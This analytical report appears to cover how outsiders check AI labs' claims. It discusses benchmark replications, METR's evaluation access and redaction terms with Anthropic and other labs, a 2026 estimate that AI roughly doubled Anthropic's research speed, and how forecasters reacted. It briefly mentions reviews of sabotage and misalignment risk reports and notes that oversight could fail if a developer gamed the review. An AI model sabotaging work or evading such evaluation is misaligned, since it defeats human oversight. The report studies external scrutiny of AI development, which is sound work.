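Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, whereas Anthropic reported in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. Both can be true, because progress also depends on computing power. Under a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that Kwa uses, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.77. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its statement, and only Anthropic has the records that would show how much of the new code is useful.

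### Academic replications

University groups and other outside researchers have mostly re-tested models that anyone can download, or re-analysed data that someone else collected. Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later work. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match a popular public test. A model that had memorised the public questions should do worse on the new ones. Some families of models, including Mistral's and Microsoft's Phi, consistently did worse, and the largest drop was about 8 percentage points in the final version of the paper. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little sign of a drop. Memorisation therefore raised some models' scores, but it did not explain the frontier models' lead.

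The other study, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, came from Epoch. Google DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper estimated how a model's loss depends on its size and the amount of training text, and labs used the results to plan expensive training runs. DeepMind hadn't released the data, so Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues recovered them from a graph in the paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the published formula fitted the data badly. Its margins of error were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 experiments to justify them, and it had probably run fewer than 500. The new fit recommended about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which agreed with the other two methods in the original paper and with how DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. The published formula implied several times more text. Outsiders took two years to find this honest mistake,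 which one of the original researchers traced to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-ran published methods for improving small open models under one common setup and found that most of the reinforcement-learning methods gave much smaller gains than originally reported. The main problem was random variation. Many of the original papers had relied on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with only 30 questions. One extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points, and a model that gets half the questions right has a standard error of about 9 points. A team that tries several settings and reports the best can easily report an improvement that is due to chance, as a lab could on LMArena.

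Other checks examine what a correct score means. METR's *Notes* summarises a study in which maintainers of software projects reviewed AI agents' solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Running the benchmark again would have reproduced the score without revealing this.

AI is also making re-analysis easier, though only where the data are public. AI wrote nearly all the code for Reich's check of METR's time horizons. Reich found that METR's margins of error should be about 14% wider once they include the uncertainty in human completion times.

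### What outsiders can't run again

The claims that matter most for timelines are usually the hardest to replicate. OpenAI never publicly released the December version of o3, and only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. Labs also withdraw old versions of their models, after which outsiders can't repeat earlier results or run new tests on them. Open-weight models remain available, which is one reason academics study them so often. But a finding that open models' scores are noisy or contaminated may not apply to the frontier labs' models, as GSM1k showed.

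Other replications are too expensive to attempt. The UK institute let models use 100 million tokens in each attempt at its simulated attacks. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at each of two simulations would cost $20,000 per model. When a lab reports its best result at an extreme budget, as OpenAI did with o3, few universities could afford to check it even if they had the model. They would also need to know the settings, and Reuel and colleagues found that developers almost never publish them in full.

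### Invention, favourable conditions or noise

If labs were inventing results, outsiders who matched the model and the setup should often have got much lower scores. None of the checks here found that at a frontier lab. The evidence is incomplete, though, because outsiders haven't matched the conditions for the 25% on FrontierMath, the loss curve or the eightfold rise in code. Inventing a score for a model the lab was about to sell would also be risky, since customers and evaluators could soon test it. Inventing a figure about internal work would be safer, so forecasters have most reason to be cautious about figures on uplift, which they increasingly rely on.

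Noise explains many small differences between open models, so forecasters should ignore a lead of a few points on a short test. But it can't explain o3's 15-point difference. Noise should also produce errors in both directions, whereas labs naturally choose conditions that make a new model look good. Favourable conditions best explain both o3's difference and the one between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, where OpenAI's higher figure came from a setup adapted to its own models.

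Trend graphs should plot lab scores, which give an early and generous estimate of what is possible, separately from evaluator scores, which show what customers can actually use. A single line combining OpenAI's 25% for o3 in December 2024 with Epoch's 10% in April 2025 would show AI getting worse at mathematics while it was improving.

A forecaster who discounted every lab claim would also make mistakes. Epoch's review supported Anthropic's claims about exploiting software flaws, which sceptics had disputed after looking at the wrong version. Kwa's estimate of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers is higher than the company's statement suggests, and METR's trial results moved from a slowdown towards a speedup within a year.

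## What can an evaluator show when the key evidence stays inside the lab?

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's loss measurements or inspect the code behind Anthropic's eightfold rise in output. But a lab can show private evidence to a few of them and let them publish their conclusions. METR has worked this way with several labs. In autumn 2026 it completed an eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models and how much of that speed comes from AI. METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

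### How METR's terms with the labs changed

METR first worked with labs through informal pilots, such as testing GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. METR said these were not audits. An auditor normally has a standard to check against and a right to see what it needs, whereas METR saw whatever the lab chose to share. Some later agreements required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the lab for approval. Readers of an approved report can't tell how many others the lab has blocked or softened.

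In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could compare the public version with the full one. METR was pleased with the process but warned that its practices wouldn't be adequate if a developer tried to game the review.

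METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which appeared in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies could not veto it, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

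The labs still had a good deal of control. A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers know that four companies finished the exercise but not how many started. They can't tell whether xAI declined to take part, left halfway or never received an invitation. If labs with embarrassing results are more likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole.

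Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it said that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without mention.

Explaining why it accepted these terms, METR wrote that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this influenced the design of the pilot and "lower-level judgment calls as the process unfolded". It set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back will probably judge more unflattering claims irrelevant than one that doesn't, and readers can't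 see which claims METR left out.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. It had promised stronger outside assessment the month before. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. METR may tell readers whether Anthropic has done so, and whether any finding depends heavily on the redacted material.

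Five days later METR published a review that it had agreed to under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions.

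| METR's work | What METR saw | Could a lab block it? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four labs | No, but a lab could leave silently | Some, not all of them noted |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Yes | None |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November 2026 | Anthropic's internal research data, over eleven weeks | No | Most of the key evidence |

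The number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a lab has been. The review that Anthropic could have vetoed has none, while the assessment with the deepest access has the most, but METR had much less secret material to disclose in the review.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment of 5 November is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a person-year. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. As usual, METR took no payment beyond free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

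METR also saw measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented".

The published part of the argument relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

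| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same, under other reasonable analysis choices | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 | |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 wouldn't surprise METR |

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent speedup. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do, in which case its scores are probably the better guide. The 1.4 figure lies outside the 95% interval for Anthropic's models, so that interval doesn't account for the uncertainty about whose models to include.

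The overall estimate is a judgement that combines the index with everything else METR saw. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with it. The range is wide for forecasting. Progress that would have taken two years at the earlier rate takes 12 months at twice that rate, but about 18 months at 1.3 times and 8 months at three times.

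METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to tell whether a model has reached it. AP (2026) left out that limit when it described the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Models could be improving at that rate on well-specified tasks and much more slowly at planning research, where Epoch's graders found them weak.

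METR then had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI, since a lab can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI by itself would have multiplied the rate by about 1.8. The corresponding figures at the ends of METR's range are 1.24 and 2.6. The 1.8 is close to the 1.77 that Kwa's method gave for overall progress, based on the growth in Anthropic's code. This agreement supports both estimates only mildly, because Anthropic supplied the data for both and METR staff did both analyses.

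On the same day, METR published a companion piece, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded in August that the models it had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. METR agreed, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could say more than an outsider because it had read the private version of the August report. In public, Anthropic had described a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its unpublished wording was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.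 It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions are accurate for 1.97, so checking the public report would not have revealed a false statement. Only someone who had seen the number could point out that Anthropic had picked the more reassuring wording. An evaluator with inside access can do this even if it can't publish the underlying data.

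### What a reader can check

METR published the AECI scores in a graph that labels the unreleased models only as "Model 2", "Model 4" and so on, but outsiders could still use it to try other interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw the graph without trend lines, with public models only, and with only Anthropic's largest models. Scores have recently risen by 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, they used to rise by about 15.

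dprkay suspected that much of the acceleration came from a single jump when Anthropic developed Mythos, its larger class of model. METR argued against a jump being the whole story, and dprkay found that the data also fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The difference matters for forecasts. A jump from building a bigger model might not recur soon, whereas a steeper slope that comes from AI doing more of the research could well continue or get steeper.

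The graph can't settle this for a sceptic, because nobody outside the lab can test the points that matter most. With public models alone, as Mowshowitz points out, a reader could argue that Mythos was a one-off step and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. The internal models are evidence against that, since including the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9. Readers can refit the line through these points, but they have to trust Anthropic's scores and METR's reading of them.

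The evidence behind METR's broader judgement is even less accessible. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but not which conclusion each piece supported or how strongly.

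Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, that could stop AI from speeding up research further. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent more acceleration. Forecasters would probably want this part of the evidence most, because a one-off doubling of speed brings a milestone forward by a limited amount, while a compounding speedup could bring it forward by years.

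Someone who accepts METR's conclusion is trusting METR to be honest, but dishonesty is probably the smallest risk, because Anthropic's staff know what METR saw and the company says it broadly agrees with the conclusions. The bigger risk is that METR misread the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5 from the same data.

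METR could also have drawn a sensible conclusion from unrepresentative data. Its table of the evidence Anthropic redacted can't include anything that Anthropic never showed it. Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data make it harder to hide something important, but METR's team was small compared with Anthropic.

Redactions can also create disagreement between readers who trust METR to different degrees. Suppose two people each give a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Both assign the published graph a likelihood ratio of 2, and both would assign the redacted evidence a separate ratio of 3 if they could see it. The one who trusts METR to have weighed the redacted evidence correctly can use both ratios and reach 86%, while the one who accepts only the graph reaches 67%. If Anthropic published everything, both would reach 86% without changing their opinion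 of METR.

### Does METR's need for access soften its findings?

A reader commented on the summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. If METR lost access to a lab, it would lose its best source of evidence, while the lab could look for a friendlier assessor. Anthropic already has other evaluators, including Accenture, which it pays.

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported it. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the results were weak evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the survey was poorly framed. METR also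 noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it can automate research completely.

METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had known only the evidence in the report. It accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. These reasons don't depend on anything secret, so even a sceptic who objects that Anthropic still got the verdict it wanted can judge whether they justify that verdict.

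Anthropic planned to revise its report after the criticism, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, so the criticism would stay public even if Anthropic fixed the text. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that Anthropic's report relied substantially on private evidence, but METR didn't assess the important question of whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

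The November assessment is harder to interpret as a test of independence. METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's public "not yet by a factor of 2", and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. So METR wasn't just repeating the lab's view or confirming its own expectations. But faster progress is good advertising for a company that sells AI. A finding that Anthropic's research had slowed would have been a stronger test of whether METR would publish something the company disliked.

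An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, October 2026). All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

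Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. A lab can have good reasons to control what its employees share, even with an evaluator it works with, but it could also enforce those rules selectively against people who share unwelcome facts. Whichever happened at OpenAI, other employees now have a reason to be careful. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If staff who disagree with their managers avoid evaluators, interviews will mostly reproduce the official view, and the evaluator may not notice. A written agreement on what employees may tell an evaluator would reduce the danger for both sides.

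### Ways to let more people see the evidence

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. It intends evaluators to see this material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" in its place. For the November assessment, Anthropic also argued that the details could help other developers go faster. The argument is self-serving, since those developers are its competitors, but it isn't absurd, because a detailed account of how a lab doubled its rate of progress would be useful to anyone who wanted to do the same.

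Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing for herself rather than for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early for evaluators to concentrate on verifying labs' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks evaluators should work more like scientists, investigating important questions about the risk of losing control of AI and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult questions.

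She expects three benefits:

- labs would learn in detail what other labs do about safety, which they seldom tell one another privately
- scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help to set standards
- everyone could see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out. Her example of coming close to the ideal is METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR described its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code. She says a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. The same isn't true of the November assessment, which is the kind of opaque judgement she had warned about six weeks earlier.

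The first benefit Cotra describes is also what Anthropic is trying to prevent. If a lab publishes a better way to monitor its AI agents, the public gains when competitors copy it. But competitors may also copy a published method that made the lab's research twice as fast, which would speed up AI development. Her argument is therefore stronger for evidence about safety measures than for evidence about research methods. Labs could still publish some evidence about research methods in a form less useful to competitors. The unnamed models on the AECI graph are one example, and Anthropic could similarly publish its computing power as a multiple of an earlier year's or release figures after a delay.

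A lab can also show its evidence to a few more people without publishing it. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and asked for the full text. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the company's reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, repeated that the missing information could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

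Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title, making a narrower request for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. Anthropic's stated reason applies much less to a confidential copy, since competitors would learn from it only if someone leaked it. A committee of politicians would need expert help to interpret data that METR and Anthropic both found ambiguous, but it could at least hear a second opinion. The committee has little practical power to force a foreign company to comply.

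The US Congress has more power to obtain the evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has called for it to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees, suggesting that Congress ask for the full assessment and everything else the company knows about the subject. A subpoena could cover documents Anthropic never showed METR, which no voluntary arrangement can guarantee. But it would single out the lab that gave METR the most access. If letting evaluators in leads to a subpoena, other labs may decide to keep them out or stop writing down awkward estimates.

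A law requiring the same access from every frontier lab would avoid that problem, because a lab couldn't escape scrutiny by refusing to cooperate or by quietly withdrawing. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to a model, including its source code. Those powers concern compliance with the Act and the risks that models pose, so it isn't clear that they cover measuring how fast a lab's research is going.

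Governments could instead send their own specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute tests Anthropic's models and could probably make more sense of the redacted evidence than a parliamentary committee. It currently depends on the labs' cooperation, as METR does. Governments also have their own interests, since they may want their country's AI companies to win or want to use the models themselves. The public would still get a conclusion without most of the evidence.

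A second conclusion would still be useful, because a reader's main worry about the November assessment is that another team might have interpreted the data differently. If the institute studied the same evidence without knowing METR's answer, its estimate would test METR's judgement but not the data, which would come from Anthropic both times. METR and the institute are also partners, so they may share some assumptions. By the formula for dependent sources, two estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

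Anthropic's own proposals may eventually require such an arrangement. White mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI. To enforce that limit, a regulator would have to measure the speed, and it would need much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

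## Did forecasters who trust labs differently move closer together?

METR's November assessment is a good test of whether an evaluator can narrow disagreement, because Anthropic had already made similar claims about itself. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This gave forecasters who doubted Anthropic's claims but trusted METR a good reason to change their minds, while forecasters who already believed the claims had little to learn from it. If distrust of Anthropic caused their disagreement, the doubters should have moved their forecasts toward those of the believers, who should not have changed theirs.

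### What Anthropic had already said

Anthropic published several widely differing measures of its own speedup in 2026. The largest was the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, is more cautious. It says that the company's internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that the model was far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. According to Mowshowitz, it also put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

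METR (2026) had also tested Opus 5.5, but under much weaker terms than in November. The test covered five tasks over 10 business days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved it, and METR said it hadn't tried to verify whether the model met any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Anthropic went further in its filing to go public, saying that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for that threshold. First, overall progress must reach, or Anthropic must expect it to reach, twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Second, AI doing the research must plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

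A reader who believed these official statements would have put AI's contribution at between 1.5 and 2 times. METR's later estimates imply about 1.8 times, within that range.

Forecasters were still right to discount Anthropic's staff surveys, though some discounted them too much. The April survey gave an average uplift of 4, and successive surveys implied a doubling about every two months. If an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20, as Kokotajlo assumed, extending that trend gives one by about September 2026. But that month, Anthropic wrote that its newest model was far from replacing its engineers.

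Some of the doubt came from METR's own earlier work. In *wunan's Shortform*, an online thread from before the assessment, readers discussed an Anthropic report in which heavy AI users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. One writer noted that if the numbers were right, even *AI 2027* had underestimated progress, but suspected they were inflated. Another didn't believe them, and cited the METR trial in which developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) had also found a discrepancy in its May survey, where the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but put the rise in the value of that work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave reasons to doubt even those figures.

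### Believers and doubters after 5 November

Mowshowitz had largely believed the labs, and made only minor updates because he had "already made major ones". He was surprised that so many others were surprised, including METR's team. He argued that people with inside information had been warning for some time that AI was speeding up research, so an outsider who saw the same information should expect to become equally worried. That argument works only if the people who speak up are honest and typical of those with inside information, which doubters question.

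Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. She called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In her essay, she also explains why doubling overall progress is a bigger achievement than it sounds.

Capabilities improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in speed, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup. After widening the 2.5 to 3 range to allow for uncertainty, she estimates that labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Ideas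 also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on a factor of about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which seems to support Cotra's figure. But in Kwa's note on the eightfold rise in code, which METR published before the assessment, a labour uplift of only 2.83 gives an overall speedup of 1.77. Cotra's method would need an uplift of roughly 4.6 to 6.5 for the same speedup, even before allowing for harder ideas. Kwa and Cotra both work at METR and were writing about the same lab, so even a reader who trusts METR completely can't tell whether the staff's 12 is about right or several times too high.

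Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. That fits his earlier private estimate that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive. In Cotra's simple model, that uplift makes algorithms improve about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt helped with the modelling for Cotra's essay but may not share her conclusions. If METR's central estimate is right, the true speedup is well above Greenblatt's range.

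Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, responded twice. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, posted on 12 November, he wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He also thought the doubling ruled out some economists' view that extra labour can't produce large gains when computing power for experiments is scarce.

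Davidson was more careful in the 18 November version. He made the update conditional on taking METR's report "at face value", and said the doubling counted against only the most extreme form of the economists' view. He also pointed out that METR wasn't confident that there were no bottlenecks, and that Anthropic had redacted its analysis of several of them. He still updated strongly towards shorter timelines, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over the research.

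Davidson also addresses readers who accept that progress has doubled but doubt METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI added little labour, each unit of research effort must be producing more progress than before. That would also make an intelligence explosion more likely, because AI researchers would benefit from the same higher returns. The main counterargument is that something else sped up, such as hiring or computing power for experiments. Training compute is an unlikely cause, since Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in it didn't explain the acceleration. Lorica listed the assessment's limits, including METR's restricted access to unreleased models, but still judged the central finding significant.

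### The AI Futures Project's jump to 2027

The AI Futures Project made the largest forecast change on record. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. They forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

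In August, Lifland and colleagues had judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, would arrive after October 2070. In November, all the authors thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which put this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. (Splitting METR's doubling multiplicatively gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, while splitting it additively gives 1.8.)

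They used several methods to get a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
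| Run the full model, keeping only futures with METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The staff reports, which sceptics distrust most, give the latest date, and the full model matched to METR's estimate gives the earliest. A forecaster who trusted METR and ignored the staff reports would therefore have shorter timelines than one who did the opposite.

The February date depends on treating METR's estimate as certain, because the forecasters discarded every simulated future that didn't match the speedup of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 4% needs a likelihood ratio of 24 to reach even odds. With a ratio of 10, they would reach only 29%. In the earlier set-up based on Noor and Yang's formula, a ratio of 24 requires at least 96% trust in the report, and an honest misreading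 of the evidence lowers that trust as much as a lie does. METR itself wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3.

The forecasters had reason to drop the 4% because it came from their model, not their full judgement, and they took the surprise as a sign that the model was wrong. They looked for the faulty assumption but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the simulated futures to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because such a small speedup implied slower growth.

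The forecasters agree more than they did in August, when their medians for the Automated Coder were 26 months apart, ranging from November 2027 to January 2030. If they all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, their medians for it can't be more than a year apart. But their probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 still range from 35% to 65%. They already had the same evidence in August, so differences in trust probably explain little of the original gap.

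### Critics with other objections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the best-known critics of short timelines, disagree with the AI Futures Project about something METR didn't measure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expected AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, but rejected the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, devoted a section to why it's hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*.

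Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, five days after METR's assessment. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they have made measuring AI that improves AI a priority for their new research organisation, STABL. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. In their example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found quicker ways to test them.

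Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't conflict with this result. The AI Futures Project's forecast does conflict with it to some extent, because the Superhuman AI Researcher it forecasts would have to be good at open-ended research within about a year. Kapoor and colleagues wrote their essay to announce a research programme, not to respond to METR, so it shows their views but not whether the assessment changed them.

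Ramez Naam reverses the usual pattern by trusting OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's work over METR's graph and the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The labs' figures are less impressive than the benchmarks, so they are harder to dismiss as advertising. Naam calls the people at METR honest and competent, but writes that Anthropic, which expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, was "irresponsible" to make METR redact its most compelling evidence.

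Naam and METR could both be right. They studied different labs, and AI might greatly speed up research by doing well-specified tasks while still failing at most long, messy ones. If Anthropic published the kind of data that OpenAI has published, readers could check whether Anthropic is really ahead or only looks ahead on benchmarks.

Brinsa doesn't dispute the speedup either, noting that Anthropic's chief executive had already called it his first concern in September. Brinsa's complaint is that Anthropic wasn't open enough in its public wording and its redactions.

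### How much of this was convergence?

The table compares the main reactions.

| Who | Before the assessment | Afterwards | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Largely believed the labs | Minor change | The labs had already said as much |
| Greenblatt | Speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 | Helped with Cotra's modelling | METR's central estimate is above his range |
| Lifland and colleagues | At most even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | Probably in 2027 | METR's report, more than any other source |
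| Davidson | Expected a much smaller speedup | Much shorter timelines | AI already helps research more than he had thought |
| Cotra (METR) | Had guessed too low on time horizons in January | Anthropic has crossed its threshold | A doubling implies a far larger labour uplift |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Institutions set the pace of change | Same position | Open-ended tasks and slow institutions |
| Naam | Lacked data on real work | Forecasts are far too fast | Internal data from OpenAI and Google |

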